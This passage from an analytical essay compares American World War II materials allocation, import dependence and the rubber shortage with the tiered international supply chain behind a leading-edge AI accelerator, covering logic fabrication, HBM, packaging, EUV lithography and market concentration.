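2. The Board compared these estimates with the supply it expected.
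3. A committee of the Board decided how much each agency would receive.
4. The Board told the agencies, which had to trim their programmes to fit.
5. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, giving each an allotment number that worked as a ration ticket for a particular programme and month.
6. Contractors passed the numbers on to subcontractors, who used them to order metal, until the numbers reached the mills.
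7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.
8. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both.

Under a second route, manufacturers of general-purpose products applied directly to the Board. They sold small quantities to many customers and could not easily trace each sale to one weapon. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. It had seven claimant agencies when the Board announced it and fourteen by the following summer, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

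To estimate its needs, an agency had to know how much metal its weapons contained at every tier. The Board made the main contractor responsible for a complete bill of materials, including parts made by subcontractors. The contractor also had to estimate the lead time, the number of months between the delivery of a metal and the delivery of the finished weapon. For a forged steel part, the lead time covered forging, heat treatment, machining, assembly, testing and transport between these steps.

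An article from the U.S. Naval Institute illustrates how officials could miscount the steel needed for ships. New York Shipbuilding needed steel plate for hulls, and General Electric needed more for the turbines inside them. If the shipyard's estimate already covered the turbines, officials who added General Electric's estimate would count the same plate twice. If they asked only about plate that the shipyard bought itself, they would miss the plate used in the turbines.

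Under the plan, Washington divided the metal among agencies, agencies divided it among contractors, and contractors dealt with their own suppliers, so officials did not have to manage every tier. Time called this "vertical" allocation, in contrast to the previous scheme, under which each producer applied separately. The plan covered fewer materials than that scheme and, in Landon-Lane and Rockoff's view, was a retreat from detailed central planning.

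Monthly data cast doubt on the plan's role in the production surge, which historians have often credited to it. Annual figures seem to support the historians, since munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff found in the monthly data that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In statistical tests, the main changes in the growth of total output came in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, when it sped up, and around the end of 1943, when it slowed, and neither date matches the start of the plan.

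They also found that metal was less scarce by then than the plan's reputation implies. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 27.5% more carbon steel than the Board expected mills to produce. Yet in the previous quarter the agencies had passed on only 93.2% of their allotments to contractors, which suggests they were not desperate for steel. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

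This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence that the economy could have done without allocation, because earlier priorities and limits on civilian production had already steered metal towards weapons. According to the air forces' history, manufacturers' complaints about aluminium largely ended after the summer of 1943 because of both the plan and better methods of shaping the metal. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest a simpler explanation for the slow start: factories and weapons take time to build. Most of the new plants were only reaching full production in 1943.

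### What slowed production

Subcontracting gave manufacturers more capacity but also more work to coordinate. A late part could delay an engine and, in turn, an aircraft. Shortages of machine tools caused such delays down to the lowest tier of suppliers. Some companies argued that subcontracting created as much work for managers as it saved. *The Production Record* cites a survey that found subcontracting helped more with large sections of an aircraft than with small parts, presumably because a few large sections are easier to schedule than thousands of small parts.

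Managers were scarce at first. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. According to one study, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast they could expand. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in production mainly on management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. Both had an interest in the answer, since Wilson's board was responsible for supply and the air forces defended their manufacturers.

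Mass production works best when the product stays the same, but crews in combat kept asking for more armour, guns, fuel and radio equipment. Aircraft companies could not keep stopping their assembly lines, so the air forces sent finished aircraft to separate modification centres to be altered. The first opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. Output figures counted aircraft when they left the factory, even if they still needed hundreds of hours of work.

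Spare parts were also in short supply. Political pressure favoured complete aircraft, and manufacturers sometimes met their schedules by neglecting spares. In May 1941 one fighter group reported that 30% of its planes could not fly for lack of parts. As late as August 1943 the air forces ordered a production cut of up to 200 B-24s so that factories could make spares for those already in service.

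### How domestic the chain was

American firms did nearly all the manufacturing, but many of the raw materials came from abroad. The table shows some of Morgan's import shares for metals and minerals in 1942–44, along with the main foreign sources (pre-war sources for manganese and tin).

| Material | Share imported | Used for | Main foreign sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Over 90% | Alloy steel | Canada |
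| Cryolite | Over 90% | Smelting aluminium | Greenland |
| Manganese | Over 50% | Hardening steel | Soviet Union, Gold Coast, Cuba, Brazil, India, Philippines |
| Tin | Over 50% | Solder, bearings, food cans | South-East Asia |
| Copper | 25–50% | Wiring, ammunition | Chile |
| Bauxite | Under 25% | Aluminium | Dutch Guiana |

The United States also imported more than 90% of its asbestos, beryllium, quartz crystals for radios, and chromite, the ore that supplies the chromium in stainless steel. More than half its tungsten and antimony came from abroad. Natural rubber, which is not in Morgan's table of minerals, was another essential import. A paper from the Washington think tank CNAS (2009) quotes an older article saying that the country imported some sixty minerals from fifty-three countries and relied entirely on foreign sources for twenty-seven of them.

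Some of these materials made up a tiny part of a weapon's weight. Steelmakers could not make good steel without manganese. Time called it the strategic mineral for which the United States relied most on imports, and put those imports at 911,919 long tons in 1937. Time's *Metals Tintinnabulations* reported that more than 80% of American tin imports came from Asia before the war, and that smelters in the British and Dutch empires processed practically all of it. Scrap could meet only about 30% of American tin needs.

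Mobilization created some of the dependence on imports. The United States had been almost self-sufficient in copper, lead and zinc in peacetime, but wartime demand exceeded what its mines could produce. Copper mines produced more than a million tons a year in 1942 and 1943, but less than 800,000 tons in 1945, because they ran short of skilled miners, machinery and ore that was ready to mine. The government closed gold mines to push miners into copper and other base metals, and the army released some miners it had drafted.

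As is commonly assumed, the United States produced most of its heaviest materials itself, including nearly all its coal and most of its iron ore and oil. It could import the rest because the Allies controlled most of the sources and enough of the shipping. American companies also owned many of the foreign mines, which made it easier for the US government to buy at controlled prices. German submarines threatened this trade, and in the first years of the war they helped sink Allied ships faster than shipyards could replace them.

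By February 1941 Britain and France had also committed $123 million to expanding American aircraft plants and speeding up their output. That was only about 3% of what the United States eventually invested in such plants, but it came early. British and French orders roughly quadrupled American engine capacity, mostly before the large American programme of June 1940 began. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* suggests that the two countries' money brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

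### Designs from Britain

The United States also received designs that its own industry lacked. In June 1940 Britain offered the design of the Rolls-Royce Merlin, one of the best aircraft engines of the time, for American production. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was organising war production, tried to persuade Ford to make it. Henry Ford refused because some of the engines would go to Britain, so Knudsen turned to Packard, another car company. Demand later exceeded Packard's output. In 1944 the air forces paid for two more Merlin plants, knowing that neither would reach full production before 1945.

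In September 1940 a British scientific mission brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This compact device generates powerful radio waves of very short wavelength, which allowed engineers to build radar that was precise enough to be useful and small enough to fit in an aircraft. By Morgan's figures, American factories had produced $3.7 billion worth of radar by July 1945, although not all of it used magnetrons.

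In 1941, Britain sent the United States a jet engine designed by Frank Whittle, along with drawings. General Electric developed its first jet engines from them, and in July 1944 it received $25 million to convert a turbine plant in Syracuse, New York, to make a later model. The Liberty ship was also based on a British design, for a cargo ship that Britain had ordered from American yards in 1940.

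These designs came from allies, but unlike raw materials they did not need constant resupply. Once Packard had learned to make the Merlin engine, it could have continued without further help from Rolls-Royce, though it would have missed later improvements. Steelmakers, by contrast, needed new shipments of manganese for as long as they made steel.

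## Who supplies a leading-edge AI chip, tier by tier

Nvidia owns no fabs, so it buys almost everything physical in its Rubin accelerator from other companies, most of them abroad. Its main tier 1 suppliers are TSMC, which makes the logic dies and packages the chip, and the three makers of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These companies buy machines, wafers and chemicals from tier 2 suppliers such as ASML, which buys mirrors and lasers from tier 3 suppliers in Germany.

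The largest share of the money goes to the memory makers. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the B200, an accelerator from the generation before Rubin, contains about $2,900 of HBM, $1,100 of packaging and $900 of logic dies. Another $1,000 or so covers packages that fail, because the manufacturer cannot recover their dies or memory.

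### Design and logic

The supply chain for Rubin starts with design, in which engineers specify the circuits and software works out where to put billions of transistors and the wires between them. The United States depends less on allies for design than for any other stage. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of design, including design software, at 85% and the Chinese share at 5%. Nvidia sells about 86% of AI accelerators, by Akimitsu's figures, but AMD, Google and Amazon also design them. Three firms hold 74% of the market for design software, and the two best known, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.

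A leading-edge chip design is tied to one manufacturer's process. *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on how the industry became so concentrated, describes a modern design as a file that any fab with a compatible process can use. But at the leading edge each manufacturer's process has its own rules, so Nvidia could not send Rubin's files to Samsung without redoing much of the layout.

Rubin's dies use N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as Notebookcheck reported before production began. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a generation, not a measurement.) Each die covers about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size anyone can manufacture, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. To make one layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, print a pattern on it with light and etch the pattern into the material underneath.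 Other steps add metal, or add atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The hundreds of steps take several months in all (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*).

Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic chips, but neither is a full alternative to TSMC. *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reports that TSMC dominates 3-nanometre production while the other two lag. Akimitsu puts 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and is out of date because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. TSMC itself remains dominant, and Epoch AI credits it with the "vast majority" of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity.

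Leading-edge logic is the one component with a large supply that could be diverted to AI, because most of it goes into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A government that controlled the fabs could therefore increase the wafers for AI about ninefold by taking them from phones and PCs, much as wartime officials wanted to take aluminium from ships' galleys. Accelerator output would not rise ninefold, because the same four companies already take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and took nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. Most of the fabs are also in Taiwan, so a government elsewhere could not give the order.

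### Memory

Each of Rubin's eight HBM stacks has twelve memory dies, according to NVIDIA, so one accelerator needs 96 memory dies as well as its two logic dies. The memory dies are a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Memory makers thin them, stack them and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon.

Buyers of HBM do have a second source, and they use it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares, rounded to whole percentages:

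| HBM maker | Second quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung more than doubled its share in a year. But a second source protects a buyer only if it has spare capacity, and Epoch AI reports that all three makers are effectively sold out. It expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Micron is American but has long produced most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States could make less at home than Micron's nationality suggests.

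The offer to pay for EUV machines shows that logic from Taiwan and memory from South Korea both depend on the same Dutch supplier, ASML, one tier up. Memory makers once had little use for EUV, but they now print some DRAM layers with it. They bought 34% of ASML's systems by value in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and accounted for half its revenue in early 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

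### Packaging and substrates

CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is TSMC's packaging process. TSMC first bonds the logic dies and memory stacks side by side onto an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. It then bonds the interposer to a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. The CoWoS-L version that Rubin uses has small silicon bridges in the interposer instead of one large sheet of silicon. TSMC said in 2026 that more than 98% of its large CoWoS packages work, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026).

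Other companies can do similar packaging. Intel's EMIB process puts a silicon bridge inside the substrate instead of using a full-size interposer, which should make it cheaper. The Taiwanese packaging firms ASE and SPIL have their own versions. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that customers have turned to SPIL and Amkor, an American firm, for extra capacity. ASE also handles bonding to the substrate and some testing for TSMC, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. By August 2026 CoWoS was fully booked, and some orders were reportedly going to Intel's plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026).

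These alternatives do not yet match CoWoS. Intel plans to produce its newest version, EMIB-T, in high volume for customers in 2027, but has not yet proven the process at that scale. Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) still describes CoWoS as dominant. Moving a product from one process to another also requires a new package design. Even so, packaging is probably the easier of TSMC's two jobs to reproduce elsewhere, and according to TrendForce's *2026 Outlook*, Intel is adding capacity in the United States, South Korea and Malaysia.

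Substrates come from a broader group of suppliers, but they all depend on a single firm one tier further up. The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging*, an anonymous online guide and so a weak source, lists eight established makers. The largest are Unimicron in Taiwan with about 22% of the market, Ibiden in Japan with 19% and AT&S in Austria with 16%. All eight build up the substrate's layers with an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it from its work on monosodium glutamate and is, according to the guide, the only manufacturer. If Ajinomoto stopped production, every substrate maker would have to stop once its stocks of film ran out, whereas the loss of Unimicron would remove about a fifth of the world's substrate supply.

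### The machines, and one machine in particular

A fab needs machines for lithography, etching, deposition (adding thin layers of material) and inspection. Five firms sell about 70% of this equipment, according to Akimitsu's figures: ASML in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Several of them compete in etching and deposition, so a fab that lost one supplier could often turn to another, though it would have to adjust its process.

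The countries that export the most chips are mostly different from those that export the machines for making them. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) covers trade in 72 chip-related products, which totaled $1.2 trillion in 2022. China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about half of all exports of finished chips, while the United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were net exporters of equipment. About 70 countries took part in this trade, but only nine regularly ranked among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment. Chip-making machines also contain chips, so equipment makers and chip makers depend on each other.

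EUV lithography is the only kind of equipment with a single supplier, ASML. The company shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and *The Geography of Compute* puts the price above $200 million each. EUV capacity is growing faster than the number of machines, because the current standard model processes 230 wafers an hour, up from its predecessor's 160, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, a number in the same range as the B-29's thousands of subcontractors. Trumpf and Zeiss matter far more than ASML's other suppliers.

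EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and does not occur naturally, so each machine has to produce its own. The light source, which ASML developed with its American subsidiary Cymer, fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser from the German firm Trumpf hits each droplet twice. The first pulse shapes the droplet and the second turns it into light-emitting plasma at more than 220,000°C, according to World of Photonics' *EUV technology on a steep growth curve*. ASML's next version will fire twice as many droplets and hit each three times, for 300,000 pulses a second, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

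Trumpf's newest laser for these machines has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*. The laser has more than twelve times as many parts as a whole wartime fighter, excluding rivets, though the counts may not be strictly comparable.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss, another German firm, coats each mirror with up to 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, and says the mirrors reflect about 70% of the light at best. Ten such reflections would leave less than 3%, and other parts of the machine reduce that further. Laser Focus World (2017) reported an estimate that about 200 watts of EUV light would have to enter the optics for about half a watt to reach the wafer. These losses are why the laser has to be so powerful, and why a rival would need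 both a powerful laser and excellent mirrors.

Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's optics, according to a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report. Heise online reports that ASML can increase production only gradually, in large part because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. Money paid to ASML, or to the fabs that buy from it, can therefore increase the world's supply of EUV machines only as fast as these two German companies can expand.

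### Why drawings are not enough

A wartime licensee could work from drawings, but drawings of a Zeiss mirror would be much less useful. If the mirror were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. To reach that accuracy, Zeiss grinds and polishes the mirror, corrects its shape with an ion beam and measures it, then repeats the polishing and measuring (Bihr, Zeiss slides, 2022). Zeiss also restricts the materials allowed in production, because invisible chemical traces can change how a surface behaves.

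A rival copying Zeiss's mirrors would also have to build the equipment to measure them, because even with perfect drawings it could not otherwise tell whether its mirrors matched. Zeiss and ASML had to develop a new measurement technology together for Zeiss's latest generation of optics, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*. The machine they built weighs 150 tons and checks mirrors in vacuum chambers about five metres across.

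Drawings leave out much of the necessary knowledge. *The Geography of Compute* argues that fabs build it up through years of trial and error and that companies have never written some of it down. Intel had money, fabs and decades of experience, yet it ran into trouble with its 10-nanometre process around 2015 and could not replace the previous generation for years. ASML and its partners also had to learn by trial and error. Their machines processed only ten wafers an hour in 2014, when chip makers needed at least 125 for EUV to pay, according to World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*. Anyone copying ASML would have the advantage of knowing that EUV works, which ASML did not know for most of the time it was developing the technology.

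Because there are so many steps, small differences in quality at each one compound into large losses. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.99% of the dies undamaged, about 95% of the dies survive to the end. If each step leaves 99.9% undamaged, 61% survive, and at 99%, fewer than 1% do. A replacement machine or chemical can therefore look almost as good as the original in a single test and still ruin most of a fab's output.

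For this reason chip makers qualify a new input, which means running it through production until they know how it affects finished chips. In Epoch AI's model of the industry, about 12 weeks pass between the use of a logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator. If a fab needs that long to see the result of a change, three attempts to adapt a process to a new photoresist take more than eight months. Engineers can test some steps separately and much sooner, but faults that appear only in the finished chip take the full cycle to find.

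Ford and Higgins had milder versions of these problems when they took up aircraft work. Apart from precision, the main difference is that Washington could press a reluctant American supplier to teach its rivals, but it has no such authority over Zeiss or Trumpf. A country cut off from its allies would have to work without their engineers.

### Wafers, chemicals and minerals

Counted strictly, the main material of a chip passes through about as many stages as a bomber's aluminium did. Miners dig quartz, smelters turn it into silicon metal, chemical plants purify the metal, wafer makers grow it into crystals and slice them, fabs print the chips, and packaging plants assemble the accelerator. That makes six stages, compared with at least seven for the B-24. Chip supply chains are deeper than wartime ones only if each of the hundreds of steps inside the fab counts as a stage.

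Wafers are the largest item in the world's trade in chip-making materials, according to Hillrichs and Wölfl. Five firms, including Siltronic in Germany, sell about 90% of them, and Japan supplies a large share. A fab that lost one of these suppliers could turn to the other four, but only for wafers it had qualified and they had the capacity to make.

*The Geography of Compute* estimates that Japan also supplies roughly half of the world's photoresist. Photoresist, most other process chemicals, and helium and other gases do not stay in the finished chip, so they do not appear on a list of its parts. The gases come from industrial suppliers such as the French company Air Liquide.

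Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. An EUV mask has to be a mirror, since glass would absorb the light. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, make most of the blank plates, and large chip makers such as TSMC put the patterns on them in their own workshops. Every new chip design needs its own set of masks.

China dominates production of the minerals that start the chain. In 2025, by Akimitsu's figures, it produced 87% of the world's silicon metal, 99% of its gallium, and 79% of its tungsten, which fabs use for tiny electrical contacts. These shares cover all uses of each material, so they can exaggerate the danger to chip makers. Other countries produced about 600,000 tonnes of silicon metal, and chip wafers need only a small part of that. Only about 9 tonnes of gallium came from outside China, but gallium goes mainly into other kinds of chip, such as those that handle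 power and optical signals. A shortage would therefore affect the equipment around an accelerator more than the silicon dies inside it.

### What the concentration scores measure

Akimitsu compares these markets using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same score, which is 2.4 for HBM and 4.9 for design software.

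| Input | HHI (Akimitsu, August 2026) | Shares behind the score | Newer or alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | ASML 100% | – |
| Gallium | 9,804 | China 99% | – |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC 90% | 5,200–6,000, counting similar processes |
| Silicon metal | 7,590 | China 87% | – |
| Tungsten | 6,242 | China 79% | – |
| HBM | 4,174 | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% | 3,913 (second quarter of 2026) |
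| Design software | 2,030 | Top three firms 74% | – |

Akimitsu's sources for ASML's monopoly date from 2021 and 2022, but no other company has begun to sell EUV machines since. The HBM score matches Counterpoint Research's shares for the last quarter of 2025. By the middle of 2026, Samsung's growth had lowered the score to 3,913, so the market had become slightly less concentrated by firm, but it had become more concentrated by country. South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%, which raises the country score from about 6,700 to about 7,200 if Micron counts as American. The country scores are the relevant ones for a country worried about losing access to South Korea.

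The packaging score depends on how widely the market is defined, though the market is highly concentrated either way. CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own process, so counting only CoWoS almost guarantees TSMC a high share. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES forecast that "CoWoS-like" processes would make up 28% of a wider market in 2026. If TSMC held the other 72%, the score would be between 5,184 and 5,968, depending on how many rivals shared the 28%. In the same forecast, DIGITIMES wrongly considered a shortage unlikely in 2026, so its figures are only a rough guide.

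The scores also count suppliers by firm for chips and machines but by country for minerals. China may have many gallium producers that compete on price, but if Beijing stopped exports, buyers abroad would lose all of them at once.

A high score shows that a tier has few suppliers now, but not how hard it would be for another to enter. Gallium and EUV lithography have almost the same score, but gallium would be easier to enter. It is a by-product of refining alumina, and Western refineries, which process about a third of the world's alumina, recover almost none of the gallium. To recover more, they would need to add equipment to existing plants. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore streams could yield five times current production, and notes that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan made gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies drove them out. Memory is somewhere between gallium and EUV lithography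 in difficulty. The Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, though it does not appear in Counterpoint's figures for HBM.

Some wartime industries were also highly concentrated. American aluminium would have scored 10,000 in 1940 because Alcoa had a monopoly, yet output still grew because more plants could use the same known smelting process. This suggests that gallium production could be expanded in a similar way, but that EUV production would be much harder to expand.

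### How the industry spread

In the 1960s chip making was mostly an American industry. The first work to go abroad was assembly and testing, which needed less skilled labour than the other stages. By the end of the 1980s Japanese firms such as Toshiba, NEC and Hitachi made about half the world's chips. Under American pressure, Japan agreed in 1986 to stop selling memory below set prices. South Korean and Taiwanese firms were not bound by this agreement and could undercut Japanese prices. *The Geography of Compute* reports that South Korea's share of DRAM rose from 5% to 40% in the following years, while Japan's fell from 75% to 20%. The American researchers Carver Mead and Lynn Conway had published design rules in 1979 that did not depend on any one factory, which allowed some companies to design chips and others to make them. Taiwan's government put about $100 million into TSMC in 1987,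 three years after ASML started in the Netherlands. Intel led the world in manufacturing for many years, but it was slow to adopt EUV, and designers without fabs took their business to TSMC. The American share of chip-making capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 12% in the early 2020s.

Nobody planned this division of labour, and some of it followed from subsidies that other governments could have paid, so it is reversible in principle. But each country spent decades improving its own speciality while buying the rest from others, and a country acting alone would have to replace those purchases.

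### What each country supplies and lacks

None of the seven countries below could make Rubin alone. The United States covers the widest range of stages, and ASML depends on it for EUV light sources. But the United States lacks the products that limit how many accelerators the world can build. "Lacks" here means that a country makes none of an input to the required standard, or far too little to replace its imports.

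| Country | Main supplies | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator designs, design software, etching, deposition and inspection machines, EUV light sources | EUV machines, most leading-edge logic and HBM, most advanced packaging, substrate film, gallium |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge logic, advanced packaging, substrates | EUV machines, most other fab equipment, design software, photoresist |
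| South Korea | HBM and other memory, some leading-edge logic | EUV machines, design software, substrate film, EUV mask blanks |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, mask blanks, substrate film, substrates, fab equipment | EUV machines, leading-edge logic in volume, an HBM maker of its own |
| Netherlands | Complete EUV machines, other lithography machines | EUV mirrors and lasers, leading-edge logic, HBM, advanced packaging |
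| Germany | EUV mirrors and lasers, wafers | Complete EUV machines, leading-edge logic, HBM, advanced packaging |
| China | Gallium, silicon metal, tungsten, accelerator designs, ordinary DRAM | EUV machines, leading-edge logic and HBM in large volumes |

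## What happened when wartime inputs were cut off

A country that makes none of an input may suffer little when it loses its suppliers. In the 1960s the American economist Mancur Olson argued that blockades and bombing usually achieved less than planners expected, because economies under attack found substitutes. In a rich country almost every commodity has uses that people can give up, so a shortage first hits the uses that matter least. His main example, recounted in a VoxEU column on his work, was British food. Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories before the war. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, yet Britons ate about as many calories per person as before. Farmers grew more, and people ate less meat and more bread and potatoes.

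Olson therefore criticised planners who chose bombing targets with input–output models. Those models in effect assume that one input cannot replace another, so the loss of any input looks crippling. But he also thought substitution had limits, and that it worked best when the economy was wealthy and the enemy cut off only part of the supply, leaving enough for essential uses. American rubber is a hard test of his argument, because the United States had the richest economy in the world but lost almost all of its supply.

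### The American rubber famine

Before the war, nearly all natural rubber came from plantations in South-East Asia. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost the whole region. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, calculates that this cut off 97% of the US supply. About 70% of the rubber went into tyres, for which no other material was suitable.

The United States imported 1,023,631 long tons of natural rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), but only 583,053 from 1942 through 1945 combined. Stocks peaked at 634,152 tons in April 1942, when the last ships from Asia arrived. At the 1941 rate of use, that was less than ten months' supply.

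In 1930 an army major named Dwight Eisenhower warned that a war at sea would quickly make rubber scarce, and in June 1941 the government's production planners set a stockpile target of 1.2 million tons. Field puts much of the blame for missing it on Jesse Jones, the banker who controlled the government's lending agencies. Jones doubted that Japan would cut off supplies and held out for lower prices. He also refused to pay for trains to carry rubber east from San Francisco, so scarce ships had to go on through the Panama Canal to New York. When a warehouse fire destroyed more than 15,000 tons in October 1941, Jones reportedly remarked that it was a good thing the government had insured the rubber, but within months the insurance money could not have replaced it.

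Other suppliers were too small to help much. The United States signed agreements with 26 governments in South and Central America, but Latin America supplied 32,800 tons of rubber in 1944, or 4.6% of American consumption, against a forecast of 120,000. Firestone's plantation in Liberia never supplied more than about 2%. Nobody had run a successful rubber plantation in the Americas. Henry Ford had tried in Brazil, where the trees grow wild, but a leaf blight spread through his closely planted trees.

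The government sharply cut civilian use of rubber. It imposed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour and rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres, since the country as a whole had plenty of oil. Total rubber consumption fell by half in 1942. Much of the saving came from uses that people could give up or postpone, as Olson would have predicted, but it was not enough to supply a growing army for several years.

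### Why butadiene was the bottleneck

The main American synthetic rubber was GR-S, short for Government Rubber-Styrene. Chemists make it by linking three parts of butadiene and one part of styrene, both small molecules, into long chains. Heating the rubber with sulphur ties neighbouring chains together, which makes it strong and elastic. The sulphur can react with the chains because each butadiene unit keeps a double bond. German chemists already made the same material under the name Buna-S, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights through a patent agreement with the German firm IG Farben.

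American companies already produced styrene. Butadiene, a gas, had no commercial use other than in synthetic rubber, so few people had experience making it and the government had no existing output to divert. Producers could make it from by-products of oil refining or from alcohol, which could be fermented from grain. Standard Oil planned to use only petroleum, in a process nobody had tested on a large scale. Field argues that the plan reflected the company's interest in a post-war market for its by-products.

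The programme also started late. In February 1941 Jones cancelled an early version of it, and his office said the country had enough natural rubber for three years. A month later he offered money for four small plants to make synthetic rubber, but none for plants to make butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, no one had started building a butadiene plant.

Officials then allowed some plants to use alcohol. These turned out to be much quicker to build because their equipment was simpler and required less of the stainless steel, pumps and valves that other war programmes also needed. The petroleum plants also competed with makers of aviation fuel for refinery gases. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and consistently produced less than they were rated for.

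By the end of June 1944 the programme had produced 425,360 tons of butadiene, enough to make about 567,000 tons of GR-S if none was wasted. The alcohol plants had made 321,370 tons, or 76%, and four of the petroleum plants 64,570. Field doubts that the Allies could have invaded France that month without butadiene from alcohol. Petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run and so made sense for a peacetime industry, but in 1943 the government needed the process it could get running first.

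### Ceylon and the limits of synthetic rubber

GR-S synthetic rubber could replace only part of the natural rubber. It was less sticky, which made tyres harder to assemble, and it heated up more when it flexed, a serious fault in large tyres. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product. In 1942 experts advised the government that only 10% of the rubber required would have to be natural. By the end of the war the share was about 30%, and for truck and aircraft tyres it was often 100%.

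The shortage moved from one input to another. The United States had too little synthetic rubber in 1943 but more than it could use in 1944, while its stocks of natural rubber fell from 139,594 tons to 93,650 during that year. Blends of the two also took longer to mill and, by Field's account, needed up to a third more labour, although another estimate puts the increase as low as 10%. A lack of milling machinery limited the output of rubber goods from January to August 1944. Labour shortages limited it later that year, as did a shortage of carbon black, the powder that strengthens tyres, in early 1945.

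The British colony of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was the only large Asian source of rubber still in Allied hands. The Combined Raw Materials Board, a joint American and British body, redirected Ceylon's rubber to the United States and the Soviet Union. Without that decision, according to Field, American rubber stocks would have run out in 1944. In 1945, the War Production Board forecast that stocks would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

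Even after the United States built 51 plants to replace imported natural rubber, its war effort still depended on an ally to supply some. Making more GR-S, the synthetic substitute, would not have ended that dependence, because each extra ton had to be used with some natural rubber.

### What a stockpile would have cost

The synthetic programme made about 3 billion pounds (1.34 million tons) of rubber during the war. Field compares the programme's cost with the cost of buying the same weight of natural rubber beforehand.

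| Stockpile | Cost | Synthetic programme | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion pounds at 20 cents | $600 million | Building the plants | $700 million |
| Moving it in and out of warehouses, and storage for four years | $180 million | Running them for two years at $2 million a day | $1,460 million |
| **Total** | **$780 million** | **Total** | **$2,160 million** |

The comparison assumes that enormous extra purchases would not have raised the price. Jones feared that growers would hold back rubber if he bid more, but Field points out that growers had spare capacity and were eager to sell. The assumption does not seriously weaken the calculation, because the stockpile would have kept its advantage until rubber reached 66 cents a pound, more than three times the assumed price.

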